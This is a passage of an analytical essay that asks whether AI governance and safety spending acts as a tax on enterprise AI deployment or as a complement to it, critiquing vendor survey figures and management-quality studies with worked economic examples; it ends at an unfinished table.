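# Is Safety Investment a Tax on AI Deployment or a Complement to It?

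## What would make safety a tax, and what would make it a complement?

Companies that use AI and the firms that sell to them disagree about whether safety work slows the spread of AI or speeds it up. Some see safety as a tax that adds a cost to every project before launch, while others see it as a complement that makes deployment more worthwhile and so leads to more of it.

Each view has supporting figures from a company that sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Sinch (2026), a Swedish supplier of customer-messaging infrastructure, surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers at large enterprises. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, blamed a "guardrail tax that slows organizations down" and argues that communications infrastructure should take over much of the safety work. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) uses records from customers of its data platform. Companies that used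 its governance tools put about 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that didn't, and Databricks calls governance and evaluation tools "key drivers" of getting there.

### Terms and settings

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that an organisation uses to prevent an AI system from causing harm. AI governance is an organisation's policies, reviews, tests, monitoring and assigned responsibilities for its AI systems. Deployment speed is how long a system takes to go from proposal to routine use. A system is "in production" when it is in routine use rather than in testing or a pilot.

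Most surveys measure only whether systems are in use, or how many, not how quickly they are deployed. Even a count can mislead, because it may include systems that aren't in use yet. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year. But 30% of the 282 were only at the stage of a documented need, and another 27% were still in acquisition or development.

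Safety investment is a tax when it leaves the deployer slower or worse off than it would otherwise be. A deployer can be slower without being worse off. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is best when nobody yet knows how harmful a technology is, because waiting brings information. A firm in that position loses months but still ends up better off. The definition also counts only the deployer's own losses. A review that protects people who could never have made the firm compensate them for harm may therefore be a tax on the firm, even if it is well worth it for everyone else.

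What a company pays for safety, and what it gains, depends on whether it builds AI models or uses them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and the risk is that an agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would directly damage the agency's reputation but not the provider's, so the provider gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Because they bargain over the fee, the provider keeps only part of the value it creates, and may invest less in safety than the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. Competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more than that amount. When the provider invests more, each agency invests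 less, although the total never falls.

Model builders also face drawbacks that a travel agency does not. Safety training may reduce a model's general capability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax, and safety tests can delay a release.

### How safety costs time

The most familiar way safety slows deployment is the review queue, where a finished project waits for approval. Zapier, which sells automation software, argues in *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* that manual reviews and central approval boards cannot keep pace with how companies now use AI. In its *The future of AI governance in 2026*, 93% of 200 respondents said that governance constraints at least occasionally keep their organisations' AI initiatives from reaching production. "At least occasionally" is a low bar, and some of those projects presumably deserved to be stopped. US federal agencies must complete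 an impact assessment before deploying any AI use that counts as "high-impact". Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO questioned said existing federal policy, such as rules on data privacy, could present obstacles to adoption.

Safety work also takes staff time. According to Sinch, 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. Reviewers can also be scarce. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials described difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Such a shortage lengthens the wait for review, even when each review is short.

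Testing also takes time, and riskier systems need more of it. ModelOp, which sells AI governance software, reports that 60% of agentic uses, in which the AI takes actions rather than just answering questions, reach production within three months, while higher-risk ones typically take six to twelve. Testing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because riskier projects are probably also harder to build.

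Delays in deploying AI in hospitals raise the same problem of attribution. In 2023 NHS England began funding 12 networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to introduce AI for reading chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation based on 51 interviews and 57 observations, found that buying and deploying the tools took longer than expected. The obstacles included governance processes that varied between trusts, but also overworked clinicians, incompatible IT systems and poor data, which a trust with no AI governance would still have faced.

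Some review delays AI systems without making them safer. Researchers and developers interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described ethics committees that lacked the technical knowledge to judge an AI system and were overcautious as a result. The study concludes that this creates barriers "without improving safety". Some tools were delayed needlessly, while others received no scrutiny at all.

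### How safety saves time

A team that finds a fault after launch has to repair it, as it would have before launch, but also has to deal with any damage the fault has already done and often go through approval again. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* makes this argument for hospitals, warning that hasty deployment without evaluation may lead to wasteful care and harm patients. The argument is about what could happen and includes no measurement of hours saved.

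Safety work might also prevent withdrawals. In Sinch's survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after a governance failure. The leading causes, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, were exposure of customer data (named by nearly a third of organisations) and invented answers or risk to the brand (22%), while 16% could not diagnose what had gone wrong. Tests before launch could plausibly catch some data leaks, and decent logs would help with diagnosis. Yet 81% of organisations with fully mature guardrails reported a rollback, a higher share than in the whole survey. Morris attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that other firms miss. If so, safety investment can raise the number of withdrawals while reducing harm, and counting withdrawals alone will make it look like a failure. The result is equally consistent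 with guardrails that do not work very well.

A better-documented saving comes from deciding in advance which actions need review, so that routine work doesn't require a separate decision each time. State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) describes a scheme of risk tiers from a survey by the audit firm Schellman. Scheduling and expense reports run unattended and leave an audit trail. Email drafts and data analysis go ahead at once, and a person reviews them within 24 hours. Anything that touches a financial system needs approval first, and only people can delete data. But 32% of the organisations with agents in testing or production require a person to review every action regardless of risk, and State of AI argues that this prevents an agent from spreading beyond the team that piloted it. Both arrangements are AI governance, so its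 effect on deployment may depend more on its form than on its amount.

The remaining saving comes from buyers' trust. A Mexican participant in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* said that, with no AI law at home, a company can get approval abroad "to buy credibility in your market". In Tsoy's model, trust lets the seller charge a higher price. Trust saves time when a customer who believes the seller's tests runs fewer of its own.

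### What "complement" means

In everyday economics, two goods are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces purchases of the other, as with printers and ink. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used a broader idea, from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, to explain how firms organise themselves. Their *Complementarities and Systems* (1994) defines activities as complements when "doing more of one thing increases the returns to doing more of another". In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), they had applied this idea to factories that were replacing mass production with flexible equipment and quick responses to the market.

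For two activities that a firm either does or does not do, this means that the gain from doing both exceeds the sum of the gains from doing each alone. Write $f$ for the firm's payoff. The test is whether the following quantity, the interaction, is positive:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{deployment alone}) - f(\text{governance alone}) + f(\text{neither})$$

Take a firm with these payoffs, in any unit of profit:

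| | Without governance | With governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Without fast deployment** | 0 | −2 |
| **With fast deployment** | 4 | 3 |

The interaction is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, so fast deployment and governance are complements. But governance is also a tax on a fast deployer, which falls from 4 to 3 when it adds governance.

Governance can lower a firm's payoff and still complement fast deployment. It lowers the payoff by 2 for a firm that deploys little, since the firm pays for a review board with little to review, but by only 1 for a fast deployer. The two are complements because of this difference alone. Equivalently, fast deployment raises the payoff by 4 for a firm without governance and by 5 for a firm with it, from −2 to 3. Complementarity is always symmetric in this way, as Milgrom and Roberts point out.

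If the payoff from doing both is 5 instead, the interaction rises to 3, and governance adds 1 to the fast deployer's profit, so it is no longer a tax. With the other three payoffs fixed, the activities are complements whenever doing both pays more than 2, and governance is a tax on the fast deployer whenever doing both pays less than 4, so both labels apply between 2 and 4.

Governance can also be neither a tax on deployment nor a complement to it. Suppose a firm's payoff is 0 with neither activity, 4 with fast deployment alone, 2 with governance alone, perhaps because governance tidies up the firm's data, and 5 with both. The interaction is 5 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −1, so the activities are not complements, but governance still raises the fast deployer's payoff from 4 to 5. Governance is a tax if it lowers the firm's payoff, and a complement if its effect on that payoff increases as the firm deploys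 more. Proof that governance and deployment are complements therefore wouldn't establish whether governance is a tax.

Testing one change at a time can also mislead a firm when the changes are complements. Milgrom and Roberts show that changes can each lose money alone but make money together. Suppose fast deployment alone lost 1, governance alone lost 2, and the two together earned 3. A cautious firm that tried each one separately would give up on both. A firm that has made only some of the changes may do worse than before it started, so an early measurement could show a tax even if the finished system has none.

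Some uses of data at work have complements. *The power of prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021), a survey of over 30,000 American manufacturing establishments, found that predictive analytics, the use of data to forecast outcomes, raised productivity only in plants that also had substantial IT capital, educated workers or a workplace designed for efficient production flow. We have less reason to expect such a clear result for governance and deployment. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviewed 73 empirical studies. The 44 that examined a few practices or resources at a time gave fairly mixed evidence, especially for organisational practices, while the 29 that compared whole systems of practices largely agreed that firms with such systems did better. One possible reason for the mixed evidence is that the interaction between two activities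 can depend on a firm's other choices, as *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Porter and Siggelkow, 2008) describes. Governance and deployment might therefore be complements in a bank but not in a games studio.

### The first test and the fiftieth

The four payoffs treat governance as either present or absent. In practice, firms choose how much governance to have, and the average effect of safety work can differ sharply from its marginal effect (the effect of adding a little more).

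Suppose a firm that runs no safety tests loses 100 to accidents, that $k$ tests reduce the loss to $100/(1+k)$, and that each test costs 1. Tsoy uses safety-training data instead of tests, and gives accident costs the same general shape because more data tends to reduce AI models' errors at a diminishing rate. The first test saves 50, and the fiftieth saves 0.04. The ninth is the last to save more than it costs, since it saves 1.11 and the tenth saves 0.91.

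A firm that runs all fifty tests spends 50 and avoids about 98 in accident costs. On average, each test returns nearly twice its cost, and the firm is far better off than with no tests. It would be better off still if it stopped at nine, spending 9 to avoid 90. Testing can therefore pay for itself overall even when more testing would be a tax. Comparing firms that have a lot of governance with firms that have very little shows, at best, the average return. A manager deciding whether to add another review needs to know the marginal return.

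The same reasoning applies to legal minimums for safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level firms would choose anyway changes nothing, while a strict one cuts their profits and might slow adoption. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful, so the results apply better to a travel agency's chatbot than to a leading developer's newest model.

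### Why moving together is not enough

Surveys record which firms have governance and which have AI in production, but none measure these payoffs. Governance and deployment can rise together even if governance doesn't help deployment.

Companies with stronger AI governance may deploy more AI even if the governance isn't the cause. One possible explanation is a confounder, a third factor that affects both. For example, a well-run company may be good at both governance and deployment. Another is reverse causality, which means that the effect runs the other way, as when a company with forty systems in production hires someone to oversee them. There may also be selection bias, which comes from who ends up in the comparison, since a company whose projects all failed may never answer the survey.

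## What do surveys of AI governance and deployment show?

Companies that report stronger AI governance also report using more AI, usually by a wide margin. Four organisations published the most striking figures between December 2025 and July 2026.

Databricks used the records of more than 20,000 organisations, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Besides the twelvefold difference for governance tools, it found that customers who used evaluation tools, which test an AI system's accuracy and safety, put nearly six times as many AI projects into production as those that didn't.

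The other three organisations relied on surveys. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 525 US professionals involved in AI governance, which the polling firm Researchscape conducted in April and May 2026. All worked at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Researchscape did not weight the answers to match US companies as a whole. *AI ROI Fails to Outpace Spend for 57% of Enterprises* (2026) is from Domino Data Lab, which sells a platform for building and governing AI applications. It draws on a survey of 639 leaders in financial services, life sciences and the public sector, which the research firm BARC conducted in April 2026. *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, draws on an online questionnaire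 that 300 IT and security professionals answered in summer 2025.

| Source | Groups compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Users of governance tools v. others | AI projects in production | Over 12 to 1 |
| Databricks | Users of evaluation tools v. others | AI projects in production | Nearly 6 to 1 |
| Schellman | "Fully mature" v. "developing" governance | AI agents in production | 78% v. 22% |
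| Domino Data Lab | Governance "fully" v. "partially" keeping pace with AI activity | Agents in "governed production" | 67.5% v. 17.2% |
| Domino Data Lab | "Fully integrated" governance v. governance "falling behind" | "Significantly improved" speed of AI delivery | 75% v. 23% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Comprehensive policy v. partial guidelines v. policy in development | Early adoption of AI agents | 46% v. 25% v. 12% |

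The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) looked at business results instead. In August and September 2025 it surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Insurance Journal. Executives whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. These are relative differences, and the gaps in percentage points are smaller. Across the whole sample, 54% reported better revenue growth. If 70% of the companies had real-time monitoring (the average take-up of the ten measures EY asked about), then roughly 58% of companies with monitoring would have reported better revenue growth, compared with 44% of those without.

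Several publishers draw strong conclusions from such gaps. Databricks calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* calls responsible AI a "performance lever" and says "the latest data proves it". Schellman writes more cautiously that strong governance "may signal" that a company is better equipped to use AI.

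State of AI, writing about Schellman's figures, accepts that the direction of causation is arguable but says that "the drag hypothesis isn't". That claim is too strong. The figures don't support the idea that governance slows deployment, but they don't rule it out. Suppose that 85% of the companies with mature governance would have had agents in production without it, because they also have better engineers. Governance would then have lowered their rate by seven percentage points, and Schellman would still have found 78% against 22%.

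### What counts as governance, and what counts as deployment

Databricks measures both governance and deployment by activity on its own platform, so a company's scores on both will tend to rise with the share of its AI that it builds there. A company that runs and governs its AI on a rival's cloud will score low on both, however good its governance is. Databricks publishes no adjustment for a customer's size, industry or overall use of the platform. The governance tools may also be part of deployment itself. Databricks describes governance as a layer that sets guardrails and rate limits, and a customer has little use for rate limits until it has AI running.

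It doesn't define the comparison group either. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) calls it "the average firm". If that means the average over all customers, users of governance tools can make up at most one-twelfth of customers, because at that share they would already account for every project in production. The twelvefold difference would then describe a small group of customers with unusually many projects in production.

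Domino Data Lab's comparison of 67.5% with 17.2% has a more basic problem, which is that its outcome, "governed production", requires governance by definition. A company running forty agents without governance would not count as having deployed any. Such companies may be common. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% had agents in governed production, 29% were scaling up agents without the governance to manage them, and another 12% were piloting agents without it.

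Counting agents in use whether or not they are governed could plausibly close the gap between the two groups, or reverse it. An overall figure of 43%, from groups at 67.5% and about 17%, implies that roughly half of the organisations are in the better-governed group. If the 29% of all organisations that were scaling without governance were all in the other half, they would make up nearly 60% of it. Together with the 17% that had governed agents, about three-quarters of that half would have agents in use beyond a pilot, compared with 67.5% of the better-governed half. The three-quarters figure is an upper bound, because "scaling" may include systems that aren't yet in routine use.

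The outcome in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) is vague rather than circular. "Early adoption" of agents could mean that a company started using them before its rivals or that it has only just begun. Neither measures deployment speed, yet the report lists "moving faster" first among the things well-governed organisations do.

### Rating one's own governance

Schellman's respondents probably knew whether their company had agents in production, but whether its governance is "fully mature" is much more a matter of opinion. While 74% believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, only 57% said that it had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% expected to pass an audit without one. Only 44% had procedures for responding to AI incidents, and 27% called their governance fully mature.

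The landing page for Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the 74% who say they are ready for an audit with the 27% who "actually are". Schellman is an audit firm, but both figures are self-ratings from a questionnaire, and a company might well pass an audit without considering its governance fully mature.

Other surveys suggest that such ratings are unstable. Box (2026), which sells cloud storage and document management, reports that the share of organisations with "established or advanced" governance frameworks rose from 24% in 2025 to 73% in 2026. It's hard to believe that governance improved that much in a year, especially as only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data. In Deloitte's survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders, 21% reported a mature governance model for agents. The questions are worded differently, so the shares needn't agree, but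 a label that applies to anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters of companies is a poor way to sort them.

Executives may also lack the knowledge to rate their own controls. EY asked its respondents to match the appropriate controls to five AI risks, and 12% got all five right. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

Inaccurate ratings of governance can make its benefits look smaller or larger than they are. If people rate their companies more or less at random, some badly governed companies end up in the "mature" group and some well-governed ones fall outside it, so the measured gap between the groups is smaller than the true one. The measured gap is too large when ratings depend on the outcome. Someone whose company has just put agents into production may conclude that its governance must be mature, while someone stuck with a failed pilot may blame governance. This could easily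 happen in Schellman's survey, because the same person rated governance and reported the outcome. Databricks' usage records avoid this problem, though they have other faults.

### Who is compared with whom

Schellman's 78% against 22% leaves out the companies between "fully mature" and "developing". Its other figures make it possible to put them back. Since 46% of all companies had agents in production, and 27% of companies were fully mature, the share among all the rest is

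$$\frac{46 - 0.27 \times 78}{0.73} \approx 34$$

Comparing fully mature companies with all others therefore gives 78% against 34%. That's still a big difference, but the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.3. Domino Data Lab's figures for delivery speed, 75% against 23%, likewise compare the best-governed organisations with those falling behind, and omit those whose governance is only partly keeping up.

The Cloud Security Alliance does better here because it also reports an intermediate group, and adoption rises at each step, from 12% to 25% to 46%. That pattern is harder to produce by picking two convenient groups. But only 26% of the 300 respondents, about 78 people, had comprehensive policies, and about 36 of them reported early adoption. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 46% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

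Grouping companies by how much they spend can also group them by size. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, found that those investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to report material benefits from AI, such as an effect on operating profit above 5%. The consultancy concluded that such investment "is not a tax on innovation". But few small companies could spend $25 million. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites a McKinsey survey in which 41% of companies with revenues of $30 billion and above planned to spend at least that much, while most companies with revenues below $1 billion planned to spend less than $5 million. McKinsey's comparison is therefore largely between very large companies and the rest.

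EY's survey covered ten governance measures and at least five business outcomes, which makes at least fifty possible comparisons. EY singles out real-time monitoring and oversight committees as the measures most clearly linked to gains. Some comparisons would show sizeable differences by chance, so the ones EY highlights probably overstate the typical effect of a governance measure.

### Which findings survive

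Most of the surveys' sponsors would profit if readers believed the findings. Databricks and Domino Data Lab sell governance tools, Schellman sells audits and certification, and EY and McKinsey sell advice. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but Google paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire. A commercial interest is more likely to influence which questions a sponsor asks, which groups it compares and which results it puts in the press release than to make its figures false.

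Survey sponsors do not always have a reason to find that governance speeds up deployment. Zapier's 2026 survey calls governance "the biggest barrier to organization-wide AI transformation". Zapier, which sells software, recommends replacing manual reviews with controls built into software. A company can market a governance product by reporting either that governance helps or that the customer's existing governance gets in the way.

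Despite these problems, a reduced version of Schellman's finding still holds: companies that call their governance fully mature are a little over twice as likely as other companies to have agents in production. The Cloud Security Alliance's result is in the same direction, but it has a smaller sample and a vaguer outcome. The direction of Databricks' result is also believable, but the factor of twelve probably reflects heavy use of the platform as much as governance. EY's result concerns revenue and costs, so it has little bearing on deployment. Domino Data Lab's 67.5% against 17.2% shouldn't count as evidence on deployment.

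The remaining evidence is a correlation between self-rated governance and having at least some AI in production. Good management or differences between industries could explain it, or deploying AI could lead companies to improve their governance. Craig Wiley, Databricks' own director of AI products, told SiliconANGLE that companies start to worry about governance once they have built enough AI to make them nervous.

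### What companies say about speed

The evidence that governance helps deployment is much weaker when surveys ask about speed rather than whether companies use AI. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford and McKinsey surveyed 759 business leaders in 2024 and asked what impact their responsible AI policies had had. Respondents could choose several answers. Among those whose companies had such policies, only 18% chose faster time to market, while 12% chose slower time to market and 17% saw no significant impact. The most common answer, at 42%, was better business operations, such as greater efficiency or lower costs.

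So at least 70% of the companies with policies did not say that the policies sped up or slowed down their products. This question addresses the effect of the policies more directly than the comparisons between companies do, but respondents had to guess, because nobody can observe how fast their company would have been without the policies. A delay caused by a review is also easier to notice than a failure that the review prevented.

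Answers were similarly balanced in 2025, when 19% of companies reported faster time to market and 16% reported slower, according to Stanford HAI. Unlike the earlier percentages, these include companies without policies. On the same basis, the 2024 figures were 14% and 12%, so both answers became more common as more companies adopted policies.

McKinsey was one of the organisations that collected these results, but its *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* leaves out both answers about time to market. It lists benefits that companies reported in 2024, including efficiency, customer trust, reputation and fewer incidents, and then predicts that organisations investing in AI trust will benefit from "faster adoption".

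Even people who work on governance don't generally credit it with easier deployment. In Schellman's survey, 43% said governance had contributed to easier AI scaling and innovation. That's higher than Stanford's 18%, though "easier scaling and innovation" is a broader benefit than getting a product out sooner.

Zapier's survey has the most detail on delays. In the first quarter of 2026, the research firm NewtonX questioned 100 leaders and 100 practitioners (managers and engineers closer to the work) at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Among leaders, 99% said that governance or risk reviews delayed AI projects at least sometimes, and 49% said they did so frequently or almost always. Two-thirds of practitioners said that governance delays added at least nine hours a month to their work. Among practitioners, 79% said that governance forced a choice between speed and managing risk, compared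 with 53% of leaders.

These answers are strong evidence that governance takes time. They don't show that it is the "biggest barrier", because the questions Zapier reports are all about governance, and respondents didn't rank it against poor data, weak demand or a shortage of engineers. The hours measure workload rather than launch delays. Zapier also excluded companies that had only experimental pilots, so it missed any whose governance had kept all their AI out of routine use, as well as any whose pilots didn't work.

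Almost all of the same leaders (96%) agreed that a different kind of governance, built into tools and workflows, lets teams move faster with confidence. But when Zapier asked what had helped them to scale AI securely so far, only 9% chose policy enforcement built into tools, the lowest share of any option. This may be because few companies have tried it yet. For now, the 96% figure mostly reflects what leaders expect, and it favours the kind of product Zapier sells.

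Domino Data Lab writes on the web page for *The Fifth Annual Domino Enterprise AI Report* (2026) that "Governance isn't slowing AI down," but it also reports there that 58% of respondents in financial services said compliance reviews slow the path from model approval to business use. Both could be true if governance saves time earlier in a project and adds time at the end. But the 75% who reported significantly faster delivery were presumably comparing their company with its own past, not with the same company without governance. Delivery seems to have improved almost everywhere, since 93% of all respondents reported a better ability to get AI into production. Better models and more experienced staff could explain much of that. The gap between 75% and 23% still needs an explanation, but it measures perceived improvement, and a company that started out very slow has more room to improve.

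### Hardly anyone measures elapsed time

None of the comparisons between well-governed and poorly governed companies reports time in days or months. The few surveys that ask about elapsed time don't connect it to the strength of governance.

ModelOp's *2025 AI Governance Benchmark Report* (2025) surveyed 100 senior AI and data leaders, and 56% said a generative AI project takes six to eighteen months to go from intake to production. The company's announcement, published by National Law Review as *ModelOp Unveils 2025 AI Governance Benchmark Report*, misreports this as 56% of projects, though each leader was summarising many projects. According to ModelOp, 80% of enterprises had at least 50 generative AI uses in the pipeline, and most had only a few in production. The leaders' estimates are therefore probably based on the few projects that had reached production, which were likely the quicker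 ones.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that nearly nine in ten organisations had delayed deployments of generative AI and agents, by an average of almost six months. They cited data security and governance concerns as the main cause. Osterman Research surveyed 750 enterprise leaders, and AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned the study.

A company that cites "governance concerns" could mean that governance delayed its deployment or that a lack of governance did. One company may have waited six months for its review board, while another may have waited because it had no review board and was unwilling to launch without one. The same ambiguity affects Stanford HAI's finding that 62% of organisations named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaling agents, compared with 38% for technical limitations.

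A better study would record the dates when each AI system was proposed and when it entered routine use. It would include systems that companies abandoned or were still reviewing, since leaving them out would make slow companies look fast. It would also compare systems of similar risk before and after a company changed its governance. Many large companies probably already have most of these dates in the registers they use to track and approve AI systems.

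## Do well-managed firms simply do both?

Good management is an obvious confounder and could by itself create a large gap in deployment between companies with and without strong AI governance.

Suppose that half of 1,000 hypothetical firms are well managed. Among the well-managed firms, 60% have mature AI governance and 50% deploy AI agents. Among the rest, both figures are 10%. Governance has no effect on deployment in this example, so within each half, firms with and without mature governance are equally likely to deploy agents.

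| | Well managed | Others | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mature governance | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Of these, deploy agents | 150 | 5 | 155 (44%) |
| Without mature governance | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Of these, deploy agents | 100 | 45 | 145 (22%) |

A survey of these firms would find that those with mature governance are twice as likely to deploy agents as those without it. The gap arises because 86% of the governed firms are well managed, compared with 31% of the ungoverned ones. It disappears among well-managed firms, where the deployment rate is 50% with or without mature governance. To make that comparison among real companies, a researcher needs a measure of how well each one is managed.

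### How economists score management

Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen developed the standard method for measuring management quality in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their interviewers telephoned plant managers, asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the factory tracks its output and what happens to people who perform badly, and graded each answer from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know they were being graded, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' financial results.

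Telephone interviews are expensive, so official surveys use questionnaires. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturing plants about 16 practices and averages the results into a management score from 0 to 1. *The international empirics of management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, 2024) brings together results from 14 countries with similar surveys. In all of them, firms with higher scores tended to do better economically, for example in productivity and profits. Scur and colleagues warn that this may be because successful firms invest more in management, though an experiment in Indian factories found that better practices raise productivity.

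The UK's survey covers firms with at least ten employees, outside agriculture and finance. Its questions are about how a firm deals with problems, which performance indicators it tracks, how it sets targets, and how it promotes, trains and manages staff. A firm scores 0 if it does nothing about problems, promotes people for reasons other than merit, and neither tracks performance nor sets targets.

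These questions leave less room for opinion than asking someone whether their company's AI governance is "fully mature", because a manager has to state how many indicators the firm tracks and how often people review them. But a questionnaire records whether a practice exists, and Scur and colleagues point out that it can miss how thoroughly the firm carries it out.

### Do better-managed firms use more AI?

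The UK's Office for National Statistics added questions about AI to its 2023 survey and published the results in *Management Practices and the Adoption of Technology and Artificial Intelligence in UK Firms* (2025). It found that 9% of firms used AI. For a firm that was average in other respects, such as size and age, the predicted chance of using AI was 2% at the 10th percentile of management scores, 8% at the median and 10% at the 90th percentile.

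Among firms that planned in 2023 to adopt AI, ONS found that 48% of those in the top tenth of management scores had done so by 2024, compared with 31% of those with median scores and 17% of those in the second-lowest tenth. This is closer to a measure of deployment speed than anything in the AI governance surveys, because it follows firms from plan to use over about a year. The evidence is shaky, though, as the sample is unweighted and leans towards well-managed firms, which leaves few firms in the lower groups. ONS withheld the figure for the lowest tenth to protect confidentiality. Plans were also a weak guide to adoption, since 38% of firms that planned to adopt AI did so, compared with 27% of those that had not planned to.

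Better-managed firms also named more obstacles. In the best-managed tenth of firms, 7% cited uncertainty about regulation or industry standards as a barrier to AI and 21% cited a lack of AI skills, compared with 3% and 12% in the worst-managed tenth. Firms that think carefully about AI probably notice more obstacles to using it. A company's complaints about governance may therefore be a poor measure of how much governance slows it down.

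A single survey can't establish whether good management came before AI use, since using AI might itself change how a firm is managed. To address this, *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) links firms' management scores from 2020 to their AI use in 2023. It covers 1,292 firms that either used AI (about a third) or considered it relevant but had neither used nor tested it. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI three years later, after allowing for size, age, industry and region. The estimated difference between a firm scoring 0 and a firm scoring 1 was 24 to 27 percentage points, depending on the other controls, but most firms' scores are much closer together than that. A score one standard deviation (0.16) higher was associated with a chance of using AI about four percentage points higher.

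The management score is still a poor guide to which firms use AI, since many well-managed firms weren't using it and many badly managed ones were. Users had averaged 0.61 in 2020 and non-users 0.59. Even together with size, age, industry and region, the score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in AI use (an adjusted R-squared near 0.02). Low values are common for yes-or-no outcomes and don't make management irrelevant.

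Management may also have more to do with trying AI than with moving it from trial to routine use. Coyle and colleagues did not find clearly higher management scores among AI users than among firms still testing it, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the ONS figures on plans. Perhaps well-managed firms start sooner but test for longer, though both results are too imprecise to tell. The distinction between testing and routine use matters here because the governance surveys mostly count systems in production.

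### Evidence from workers and factories

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a stronger link by surveying workers. Early in 2026 they asked people in the United States and six European countries whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone performs badly. Workers who rated their employer one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in their jobs.

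Each worker both rated the employer and reported AI use, so general enthusiasm for the job could have raised both answers. A worker who expects a bonus for good work also has a personal reason to try AI, whether or not the firm deploys it well.

Bick and colleagues also found that countries with higher average management scores have more firms using AI, with a correlation of 0.81 across eight countries. This is weak evidence, because the management scores date from 2013 and 2014 and cover only manufacturing. Richer countries also tend to use more AI, and eight countries are too few to separate the effect of management from that of wealth.

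*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in a 2021 survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants. Plants that did more monitoring and target-setting used more AI. But plants that tied pay to targets, promoted on performance and moved quickly against underperformers used less AI. These are much the same practices that went with more AI use in the survey of workers.

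Both results could be right, since an office chatbot and a camera that inspects parts on a production line require different things of a firm. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that good management is a single quality that leads firms to adopt every kind of AI.

McElheran and colleagues also found signs that AI can damage management. They estimate that at plants more than 25 years old, adopting AI led managers to abandon structured practices, such as having front-line workers review performance indicators. To separate cause from effect, they compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not. This works only if AI expertise affects management solely through the plant's use of AI, which is open to doubt.

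If AI does erode management, a survey taken after adoption will understate how well managed AI users were when they decided to adopt it, and so understate management's role as a confounder. The UK results show no sign of this, since Coyle and colleagues found that AI adoption was linked slightly more strongly to management scores from 2023 than to those from 2020.

### General competence or something AI needs?

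"Well-managed firms do both" could mean that some firms are good at everything, in which case governance may be just another sign of a good firm. It could also mean that AI depends on particular practices that only some firms have. Some of the practices that a management survey measures might then help deployment directly, and AI governance might help in the same way.

Coyle and colleagues favour the second reading. Management scores predicted the use of AI and, less strongly, cloud computing, but not robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. They argue that if well-managed firms were better at everything, higher scores should predict greater use of every technology.

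Yet in the same survey, ONS found that predicted use of all five technologies was higher for firms at the 90th percentile of management than for those at the 10th. It rose from 1% to 3% for robotics and from 48% to 70% for specialised software. The results differ largely because Coyle and colleagues left out firms that said a technology did not apply to them. When they counted those firms as non-users, most of the missing links between management and technology use appeared.

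| Technology | Share already using it, among firms it applies to | Management coefficient, firms it applies to | Management coefficient, "not applicable" counted as non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
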